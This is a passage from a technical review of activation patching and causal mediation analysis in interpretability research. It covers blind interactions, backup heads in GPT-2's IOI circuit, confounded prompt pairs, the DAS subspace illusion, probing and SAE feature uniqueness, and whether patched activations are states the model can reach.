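Single-site patching produces only the first three rows, where the hypotheses agree. They differ on whether B's effect depends on A. Under the first hypothesis, raising b from 0 to 3 always adds 3. Under the second, it adds 3 when A is clean but 9 when A is set to 2.

The fourth row shows clamping, which means patching A while holding B at its clean value. Clamping separates these two hypotheses, but a researcher who always clamped B when patching A would have a different blind space, because the states would lie on the vertical and horizontal lines through the clean point, where (a − a₀)(b − b₀) is zero. Unless the sloping line is flat, each design can detect differences that the other cannot. Using both designs still leaves a blind term, the product (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)(b − b₀).

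### How much single-site patching misses

The size of the blind space depends on the class of hypotheses considered. Kadu and colleagues use polynomials of degree at most three. With two sites, such a polynomial has ten coefficients. Patching one site moves along a straight line, where the polynomial reduces to a cubic in one variable with four coefficients. The two lines share the clean point, so single-site patching fixes 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent quantities and misses the other three, or 30% of the dimensions of the class. The missing three are the blind term itself, the blind term times a, and the blind term times b.

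With five sites there are 56 coefficients, but the five lines through the clean point determine only 16 quantities, so single-site patching misses 71.4%. This share grows with the number of sites because the number of possible products grows faster than the number of lines. Joint patching would determine every coefficient if the researcher tried all combinations of four values per site, but this takes 16 runs for two sites and 1,024 for five.

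These percentages count dimensions, so they don't give the probability that a real network contains a hidden interaction or the size of the resulting error. They also assume that the connections between sites are linear. If a connection is a normalisation step, the second line becomes a curve, and a polynomial must have degree 5 or more to be zero on both the first line and the curve. If it is a softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) or a gate, no polynomial interaction of any degree stays hidden. These proofs all concern idealised connections between single numbers, and Kadu and colleagues point out that they don't show that any full transformer has an exactly blind mechanism.

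They found no exact blindness in trained models either. They analysed 185 runs, each on a pair of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. In every run, the single-site states could in principle distinguish any two cubic hypotheses, because B's recomputed values scattered around the line, not exactly on it.

Scatter is only weak evidence, though. In 171 of the 185 runs, the blind term's mean square was more than ten times larger on states reached by joint patching than on single-site states. Some randomly chosen cubic terms reach similar ratios, but in 180 runs the blind term's ratio exceeded that of 95% of the random terms tried in the same run. An interaction of this form would therefore affect single-site results only slightly, and a small error elsewhere in the hypothesis could hide it. The researchers did this analysis after inspecting the data, and many of the runs share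 prompts. The analysis also measures only how visible such an interaction would be, not whether the models have one.

Comparing single-site and joint patching in this way can give the wrong result if the two use different ranges of replacement values. In these runs, the single-site patches included values beyond those the heads took on any prompt. When the joint patches did not include such values, joint patching appeared weaker than single-site patching for some hypotheses in 105 runs. After Kadu and colleagues matched the ranges, this happened in only nine runs.

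### The four-point contrast

A researcher who wants to know whether B's effect changes when A changes can run the missing combinations directly. Let A be an S-Inhibition head and B a Name Mover in the IOI circuit. Write Y(u, v) for the logit difference when the researcher sets A's output to u and B's output to v, and write 0 for a head's clean output. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt without changes, which gives Y(0, 0).
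2. Replace only the Name Mover's output, which gives Y(0, v).
3. Replace the S-Inhibition head's output and force the Name Mover to keep its clean output, which gives Y(u, 0).
4. Replace both outputs, which gives Y(u, v).

The second run minus the first gives the Name Mover's ordinary single-site effect, E₀. The fourth run minus the third gives its effect after the S-Inhibition head has changed, Eᵤ. The four-point contrast is the difference between the two effects:

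$$T(u,v) = E_u - E_0$$ If the effect carries over exactly, T is zero. In the toy example, T is (5 − 2) − (3 − 0) = 0 for the additive hypothesis and (7 + 2) − (3 − 0) = 6 for the other. The test doesn't require anyone to summarise a head by one number or to choose a class of polynomials. It costs two runs per combination beyond what single-site patching already provides.

Kadu and colleagues applied it to all twelve pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover in GPT-2 small. With three prompts, this gave 36 cases. They kept 31, excluding cases where joint patching barely changed the output or the run produced an error. In each case they tested 256 combinations of replacement values and took the root mean square of T. The median of this value across cases was 0.007 logits. As a share of the Name Mover's typical effect in the same case, the median was 2.62%. So the effect usually carried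 over closely, although individual combinations could depart further. In the median case, the largest departure was 17.4% of the typical effect.

Nobody could have learned this from the single-site data. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to those data and used it to predict T, the median error was 7.45 logits, compared with an error of 0.010 from predicting zero.

They had chosen this analysis after seeing the results, so they preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. Its two criteria for size were that the typical contrast be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effects in at least seven templates. All eight met both criteria, which are fairly lenient. The first threshold is more than ten times the contrast in the original data. The second is about 6.5% of a typical effect, because the full range was typically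 about 6.5 times the typical effect. The replication confirms that the contrast is small, but it doesn't establish the specific figure of 2.62%.

A third criterion compared the S-Inhibition heads with four heads from the first four layers that have no known role in IOI. Most contrasts for these control heads were so small that they were hard to separate from rounding error. Only 111 of 268 exceeded ten times the estimated error, compared with all 281 contrasts for the IOI pairs, so the comparison is unresolved under the preregistered rule. Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, because the control heads differ from the S-Inhibition heads in depth as well as in role. The plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still describe the result as exploratory.

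### Why larger interactions can coexist with this result

A departure of 2.62% looks hard to reconcile with the interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in the same circuit, such as the −2.281 for L9H9, but the experiments treat the Name Mover differently. In the four-point test, the researcher sets its output in every patched run where the S-Inhibition head changes. S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, and therefore what they write, so setting the output removes that influence.

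The algebra shows how much this matters. The cross-interaction between two heads also combines four runs, but when the researcher ablates A alone, B is free to recompute. Let w be the output that B then produces. If u and v are the heads' corrupted outputs,

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = [\,Y(u,w)-Y(u,0)\,] - T(u,v).$$

The bracket is the part of A's influence that passes through B's response, and it can be large even when T is zero. In a chain where B copies A and the output copies B, T is 0 and the bracket accounts for the whole cross-interaction of −1. The IOI result therefore suggests only that the later layers combine the two heads' outputs almost additively once those outputs are fixed.

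The interaction for L9H9 is broader still, because it compares a fully clean bypass with a fully corrupted one. The two differ in the names in the prompt and in every other head, whereas the four-point test changes a single S-Inhibition head.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives a related result for weight edits in two different layers. The interaction between the edits exactly equals the double integral of a mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of one edit changes as the researcher gradually applies the other. The earlier edit can affect the later one only by changing the residual stream that arrives at the later layer. This change affects both what the later layer computes and what the residual stream carries past it. Forcing a head's output, as Kadu and colleagues did, leaves only the second effect.

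### Removing a known set first

The four-point contrast tests a pair the researcher has already chosen. To find unknown backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead removes a set of heads known to matter and measures how much the effect of each remaining head grows.

The paper uses a small example to show why the removal is necessary. Let q be 1 when the Name Movers work and 0 when they have been removed, and let b be 1 when a backup works and 0 when it has been ablated. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b. In the intact model q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to b is zero, as it would be for a head that plays no part in the task. Once the Name Movers are removed, ablating the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0. The formula is equivalent to 1 − (1 − q)(1 − b), so a perfect backup contributes only through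 a blind term.

In GPT-2 small, ablating the three Name Movers and the eight documented backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30. The effects of ablating each of the eleven heads separately add up to only 0.67. These ablations set a head's output to zero, so the figures aren't directly comparable with effects based on corrupted prompts.

The method scores a head by the change in the model's whole output distribution, so it doesn't require specifying the correct answer. Removing three Name Movers changes another head's effect by the sum of seven interactions: the head with each Name Mover, with each pair of them, and with all three. The method obtains this sum without measuring each term, which saves time but can hide positive and negative terms that cancel.

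Its main assumption is that the researcher already knows which heads to remove. This requirement is not very strict, because removing a single Name Mover identified the documented backups about as well as removing all three. But when the three Name Movers were replaced with sets of three other heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, a random backup outranked a random non-backup only 40% of the time, compared with about 94% for the real Name Movers. Removing four unrelated heads along with the correct set lowered the figure from about 94% to 74%.

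The method takes little compute. With 141 candidate heads, it needs 283 passes through the set of prompts, plus one clean pass. On one GPU with 48 prompts, scoring took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

Only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, so the paper also tested whether the top eight carry out the repair. After removing the Name Movers, it held these eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, which stopped them from responding to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random sets of eight heads, though results varied widely across the random sets.

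### Pinning the heads that could compensate

*Slaying the Hydra* includes the same operation, holding downstream components fixed, in its definition of an effect. It calls the fixed components witnesses, a term from the philosophical and mathematical study of actual causes. In the rock-throwing example, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle stays intact without Suzy's throw, so her throw has an effect again.

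For a set of patched heads M and a set of pinned downstream heads W, the noising effect becomes

$$\mathrm{TIE}_{M;W} = Y(a,M(a),W(a)) - Y(a,M(a'),W(a)),$$

where a and a' are once more the clean and corrupted prompts. The heads in W keep their clean values in both runs, so they cannot compensate for the change in M. Researchers rarely know in advance which heads to pin, so the paper averages this effect over many choices of M and W, a quantity it calls the witness-integrated set effect.

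In the IOI circuit, the ordinary noising effect was 0.74 for the backup heads and 0.14 for the Name Movers, which makes the backups look more important. With witnesses pinned, the effect was 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the Name Movers, which reverses the order.

Pinning can hide a real effect when a pinned downstream head is part of the mechanism. If the first head in a chain affects the output only through the second, patching the first has no effect while the second keeps its clean value. The averaged effect therefore depends on how often the researcher pins such heads, and two studies that sample their pinned sets differently estimate different quantities.

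Calculating the average directly requires many runs for every head. The paper instead uses JuntaLearner, an algorithm that learns which sets are worth patching. It gives each head a score and repeatedly draws random sets, favouring heads with high scores. After patching each set, it raises the scores of heads that appear to increase the effect. The sets start large, so that a head and its backup can fall into the same set, and shrink during training. For GPT-2 small, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

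The final ranking comes from the recorded adjustments, after some rescaling and clipping that the paper describes as engineering choices. A head's rank is therefore not an estimate of its mediation effect.

Training time depends on the number of steps, sets and prompts, but not on the number of heads. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3 1.7B, training was two to eight times slower than separate patching.

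So far, the improvement in the rankings is modest. The paper scored circuits on three models and five tasks, with 1 as the best possible score. With one fixed configuration per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 for how much damage patching the circuit does, and ordinary single-head noising averaged 0.64. Both averaged 0.59 for how much performance the circuit preserves by itself. For how specific the damage is to the task, JuntaLearner averaged 0.48 and single-head noising 0.47. Choosing the best configuration separately for each task and each score raised JuntaLearner's averages to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but single-head noising didn't have this advantage.

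These results also provide little evidence about witness pinning, because none of the three fixed configurations pins any heads. According to a statistical model fitted to all the training runs, pinning every available downstream head lowers all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3 1.7B, pinning them all makes the damage more specific to the task but lowers the other two scores. Pinning corrected the order of the Name Movers and their backups, but the paper does not yet explain why it helps in some models and not others.

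## Unmeasured confounding in prompt pairs, features and directions

A researcher who patches a whole head on one prompt pair sets the head's value themselves, so they can measure the effect of swapping in the value from the other prompt without ruling out confounders. But researchers usually report the result as a claim about a concept, such as that the head carries the repeated name or that a direction in its output represents gender. They can't set a concept directly. They can only change a prompt or copy activations between runs, and either may change something else along with the concept.

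### Prompts that differ in more than the concept

The S-Inhibition heads of the IOI circuit could steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name by its identity (avoid "John") or by its position (avoid the second name in the sentence). Suppose a researcher wants to measure the identity signal in one of these heads. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt ends in "Mary gave a drink to". This changes the repeated name from "John" to "Mary", but it also changes that name's position from second to first.

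Let α be the fall in the clean logit difference when only the identity signal changes, and β the fall when only the position signal changes. Noising the head changes both signals and lowers the logit difference by 3. If their effects add up, the experiment shows only that α + β = 3, so it doesn't support the researcher's conclusion that α = 3.

A third prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", separates the two signals because it repeats "Mary", but in second position. Inserting the head's value from this prompt into the clean run changes only the identity signal, so the resulting fall in the logit difference is α. If the logit difference doesn't change, α is 0 and the whole effect came from the position signal, which the researcher never mentioned. Swapping only the two opening names of the clean prompt changes the position signal alone, so inserting the head's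 value from that prompt gives β. If α and β don't sum to 3, the two signals interact.

The real heads are close to this case. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that Wang and colleagues found position to be the dominant part of the signal.

But the third prompt separates only these two signals. It also changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John", so if α had been large, the head might have carried the answer rather than the name to avoid. To check that, the researcher would need a prompt with a third name, such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to".

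The table compares four possible second prompts with the clean prompt.

| Second prompt | Names in the text | Repeated name | Its position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary …, John gave | same | same | changes | same |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | same | changes | same | changes |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | same | changes | changes | changes |
| When Alice and Bob …, Charlie gave | all new | none | none | none |

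"Swapping the names" could describe either of the first two, but they are different treatments. Makelov and colleagues used the first. The answer is "Mary" in both prompts, so the total effect of changing the prompt is close to zero. But when they patched the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, the logit difference fell by 123.6% on average, enough to put the wrong name slightly ahead. The indirect effect through the position signal is large, and a direct effect of about the same size cancels it, because in an ordinary run the names change position along with the signal.

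With new names, the total effect is large, and the contrast combines the names' identities, the repetition and the position. Induction head L5H5 ranks very differently under the two kinds of corruption, but the results don't conflict, because the effect through L5H5 is defined only for a specified treatment.

A confounded contrast is sometimes harmless. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) checked six subject-verb agreement tasks from CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside language models. The prompt pairs in these tasks change both the noun and its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the noun, the output moved by 0.00 times the total effect on average, so the choice of noun hadn't produced the apparent effect of number. Their new pairs still can't separate the concept of number from other features of plural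 word forms.

To rule out this kind of confounding, researchers need to list what else the component might encode and, for each item, find a prompt that changes it without changing the named concept. Some data can't provide such prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if sentiment and topic always change together, a method can recover only their combination.

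### Patching only part of an activation

Many researchers patch a single direction in an activation, hoping to isolate one concept. Let h be the activation on the clean prompt, h' the activation on the corrupted prompt and Δ = h − h' the difference. Denoising along a direction d, a vector of length 1, gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h' + (d^{\top}\Delta)\,d$$

Everything perpendicular to d keeps its corrupted value, so the patch does not restore any part of the concept that lies there. Suppose the concept changes two numbers in the activation by 1 each, and the later layers add them up. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 2, but patching only the first number raises it by 1. A medical study has the same problem if it records whether people found a job but not what the job paid.

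The part of Δ left unpatched can also make the patch's effect too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example where Δ = (1, 0) and the later layers again add the two numbers, so patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the activation by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. The remainder of Δ, (0.146, −0.354), would have lowered the output by 0.207. The extra 0.207 comes from changing the second number, which is the same on both prompts.

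They prove that when the later layers are approximately linear, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) divide activations differently. An SAE is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

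$$h = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here b is a constant, f is how active each feature is, d is the feature's direction and ε is the reconstruction error, which the SAE fails to capture. Suppose the clean activation raises the logit difference by 1.0, of which the feature labelled "repeated name" contributes 0.5, a near-duplicate feature 0.3 and the error 0.2. Patching only the labelled feature gives 0.5, which misses half of the effect. Deleting the error term doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the run before the researcher patches anything.

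The arithmetic in this example is also too simple because, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, the effects of an SAE's features need not add up to the effect of the whole activation. The whole component is also worth patching, followed by the error term and the remaining features, to see how much of the effect the named feature doesn't account for.

### The subspace illusion

Researchers often find the direction to patch with distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching makes the model behave as if a concept had changed. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can find such a direction even where the model doesn't normally carry the concept.

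They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, since its value is always 0. Only the third unit passes x to the output.

We now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally.

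1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the receiving run and (5, 0, 5) in the other, so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along the patched direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched hidden values are (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch produced exactly the output that an input of 5 would have produced, although it never changed the third unit. The difference in the disconnected unit determined how far the patch moved the activations along the combined direction, and this movement activated the dormant unit.

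Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same phenomenon in GPT-2 small. Each MLP expands the 768 numbers it receives to 3,072 hidden values, and a matrix compresses them back to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. They trained one direction in the hidden values of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, using the IOI prompts whose opening names trade places. They tested both directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

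| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the Name Movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

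Patching the direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP slightly increases it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminates most of its effect, whereas the direction in the residual stream loses little of its effect in the corresponding test.

Makelov and colleagues think it is less likely that the MLP carries the position signal in two subspaces that normally cancel, though this could also explain the result. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. A successful patch of this kind is therefore weak evidence about what the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

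### The reply and later evidence

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first argue that, in the toy network, if an illusion is any effect that shrinks when the disconnected part is removed, then the third unit counts as one too. Part of its direction lies in the space that does not affect the output, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

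Their objection holds, and the same calculation gives 40% for the supposedly illusory direction, so it ranks the two directions in the wrong order. The result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the remaining vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, makes the discrepancy larger. In fact, both directions then recover the whole effect. With either scaling, the test can't identify the misleading direction in a network with a single number as output. It can be more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs, but the toy example shows that the test isn't sufficient alone.

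They also object to the metric. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50%. But the average logit difference here was about 3.5, so it fell by around 1.6 logits, which is large for one of several components in a circuit contributing to the same signal.

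They also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the facts that GPT-2 XL recalled, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so the direction may encode nothing more general than "return the other answer". This is a serious problem for the factual experiment but not for the IOI one, whose test used new names and templates.

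The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 small carries the position signal. When Wu and colleagues trained their own directions, patching flipped the prediction about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% of the time in the MLP. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that works at a site that doesn't carry the signal. Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case of this "interesting evidence of latent causal structure".

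Mediation analysis can settle part of this, because the two patches estimate different quantities. The whole-MLP patch measures the indirect effect of the prompt change through the MLP, and that effect has the wrong sign to explain the behaviour. Patching along the learned direction shows what the network would do if the MLP held a mixture of values from both prompts. This may be worth knowing, but it does not measure how much of the prompt's effect goes through the MLP.

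These two quantities often differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with patching the whole residual stream at 18,221 sites (combinations of layer and sentence region) in six small models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though the whole-stream patch had no significant positive effect, alone or combined with one other region. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the total effect.

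They attribute the excess mainly to the training objective. DAS normally maximises the probability of the other prompt's answer, which rewards any direction that pushes the output further towards that answer. When they trained it to match the effect of the whole-state patch instead, most of the excess disappeared.

Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation doesn't detect every illusion. In the toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden layer. And in GPT-2 small, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole stream. So they also checked which components use this direction, and showed that the S-Inhibition heads write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two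 random directions.

Other papers try to prevent the problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that share little information with one another, instead of those with the largest patching effect. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports only the margin by which a learned subspace beats random subspaces and other baselines. Random subspaces are a weak control because they don't reproduce the search that finds the misleading directions. A stricter control would run the same search in a layer with random weights.

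### Directions chosen by correlation

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from an activation. Even if a probe can predict from a layer 15 activation whether a model is about to refuse a request, layer 15 may not cause the refusal. As Joshi and colleagues explain, an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the layer 15 activation and the refusal.

Suppose an early layer detects that a request mentions a weapon. Layer 15 copies this signal, but whether the model refuses depends directly on the early signal. A probe on layer 15 could then predict refusals perfectly, although changing the copy would have no effect on them. The mention of a weapon corresponds to the hidden coin in the earlier worked example.

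In human data, a researcher would have to measure the hidden cause or find proxies for it. Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders*, reconstruct hidden causes from proxies, for example using a person's job type and postcode as proxies for their preferences as a customer. This works only if the proxies reflect the hidden cause well enough. A researcher with access to the network can instead patch the probed direction and see whether the model still refuses.

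Such tests can come out negative. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a pretrained model in which a linear probe can detect a prompt's moral framing, but the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

If the patch changes the refusals, the direction has a causal effect on them, but it may still be mislabeled. When all the harmful requests in the training data mention weapons, a probe trained to detect harmfulness may have found a direction that represents weapons instead. To separate the two, the researcher needs harmful requests that don't mention weapons, such as requests for help with fraud, and harmless requests that do, such as a question about swords in a museum. The researcher would have to patch in the direction's values from both kinds of request, because the probe's accuracy on them would again show only a correlation.

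Joshi and colleagues organise these distinctions with Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, which includes the probe's accuracy. The middle rung is intervention, which includes how often the model refuses after someone changes the activation. The highest rung is the counterfactual, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular request that it actually answered. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the middle rung and consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

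That seems too pessimistic about activations, because we can answer the counterfactual question for a request by rerunning it with a different activation. It fits claims about concepts better, because nobody can rerun a request with "less harmfulness" and everything else unchanged without first deciding which words or numbers count as harmfulness.

### Features that are not unique

More than one set of SAE features can fit the same data. If an autoencoder represents speech and music with two features, an equally accurate one could use two mixtures of them, as long as its decoder undoes the mixing. Preferring sparse features narrows the choice, but Joshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

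Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe work by Leask and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and some features could be broken down into combinations of others. The effect measured by patching one feature therefore depends on the SAE's dictionary, and a different dictionary might divide the same effect among other features.

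To show that a feature is unique, a researcher needs assumptions about how concepts vary in the data. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the concepts vary in enough different combinations, the method provably recovers them, apart from their order and scale. This condition would be hard to check for a language model's training data, since nobody has a full list of the concepts. A more limited test is to train several SAEs and see whether the patching result holds in all of them.

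Some researchers don't think uniqueness is necessary. Joshi and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view of Neel Nanda and others, who would judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. People have induced refusals by adding directions called steering vectors to a model's activations, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. Neither required proof that the features were the only correct ones.

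Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail in deployment. They point to SAE-based probes that stopped working when the data changed. These failures show that the test data were too narrow, but testing on broader data could reveal that without any theory of unique features.

Which side is right depends on the claim. If a company uses the refusal probe to filter requests, it can measure how many harmful requests the probe misses, and it may not matter whether the probe detects harm or weapons. The difference does matter if the company wants to remove the direction so that the model stops refusing harmless questions about swords, because a direction that represents harm would be the wrong one to remove.

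## Whether the patched activation is a state the model can reach

Patching a direction, a neuron or a whole head can put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, so the result may be weak evidence of how the network handles real text. Two assumptions of mediation analysis, positivity and consistency, concern this problem.

### Positivity and consistency after a patch

For a patched head, positivity requires that some prompt could give the head its inserted value while the bypass is in the state it has in the patched run. When L9H9 is denoised and the corrupted prompt has new names, the head's clean value writes "Mary" into the residual stream. But L9H9 copies names from the text, and the corrupted text doesn't contain "Mary", so probably no prompt puts the network in this state. L9H9's PIE, the largest of any head, was nevertheless measured in that state. If the corrupted prompt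 ended in "Mary gave a drink to" instead, the head could at least attend to a "Mary" in the text.

Positivity, taken literally, fails for nearly every patch because prompts are discrete and an exact combination of activations rarely recurs. It is more practical to ask whether the patched state is about as close to natural states as natural states are to one another.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that consistency fails in people if an exposure affects someone differently when they choose it than when a researcher assigns it. Consistency can't fail this way in a network if the researcher sets the complete state, since later layers compute the same result from the same numbers regardless of where those numbers came from. It can fail if the researcher describes the mediator in words, such as "plural", because many different activations fit that description and the network may respond differently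 to the one a researcher constructs than to those it produces itself.

Mediation analysis also assumes composition, Y(a) = Y(a, M(a)), so setting the mediator to the value it would have had anyway does not change the outcome. Researchers can test this by patching a head with its own cached output from the same run. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction generally fails the test because the reconstruction leaves out the error term.

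### Patching one coordinate at a time

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations in most cases. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius 5 around (0, 0). A patch that takes the first coordinate from (4, 0) and the second from (0, 4) produces (4, 4), which lies outside the disc.

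| First coordinate from | Second coordinate from | Patched activation | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (5, 5) | 7.07 |

The first patch produces an activation on the edge of the disc. The second produces one outside the disc, at √2 times the radius from the center, although each of its coordinates occurs naturally.

Every patch stays inside the set of natural activations only if the set contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. Among convex sets, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the patched axes do this. For any other convex set, some patch will produce an activation outside it, but the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

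The same reasoning applies to whole heads if we treat each head's output as one block of coordinates in its layer's state. Patching a head is then guaranteed to produce a natural state only if every value of the head's output can occur with every state of the bypass, which is the positivity assumption. Heads in the same layer take their input from the same residual stream, so their outputs are unlikely to occur in every combination.

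Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models for three methods: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, passing activations through an SAE, and patching with a variant of DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a natural baseline was. They point out that this doesn't invalidate the methods or the published conclusions based on them.

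### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that a claim is about. Suppose later layers use only the sign of an activation's second coordinate, and the natural activations include (10, 8) and (2, 1). Patching the second coordinate of (2, 1) into (10, 8) produces (10, 1). Even if this combination never occurs naturally, its second coordinate is still positive, so the output is the same as for (10, 8).

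A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. The dormant direction in the subspace illusion is one example. Another is their small network, which computes three hidden units from an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄):

$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)\\ u_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)\\ u_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)\end{aligned}$$

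ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. To turn a class B activation into a class A one, the researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Value | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
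| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two As | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches change the classification to A, but the first does so entirely through u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. Consistency fails because this patch produces class A through a different unit from the one that produces it naturally.

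To confirm that divergence caused the change, the paper moves the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural As, and the score falls to zero. This check is weaker than it looks because it also removes the effect of the second patch, which worked through u₁, a unit that class A does use. For both patches, the nearest point is the average of the two As, which scores zero even though each A scores above zero.

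Some divergences have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can change the prediction to a third class, C. The signal must exceed 1.25 to do this with natural activations, but only 0.75 with the first patched activation. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss the problem. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that could affect later layers and repeating the patch in several contexts.

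*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for interpreting the models that score answers during training, automates part of this check. It measures how far a patched activation is from natural ones, relative to how much natural activations usually vary in each direction. It then classifies a distant patch as harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. The distance is useful, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to harm. A patch can have a large effect through the normal mechanism, and a patch whose effect appears only in other contexts will be classified as harmless.

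### Training patches to stay close

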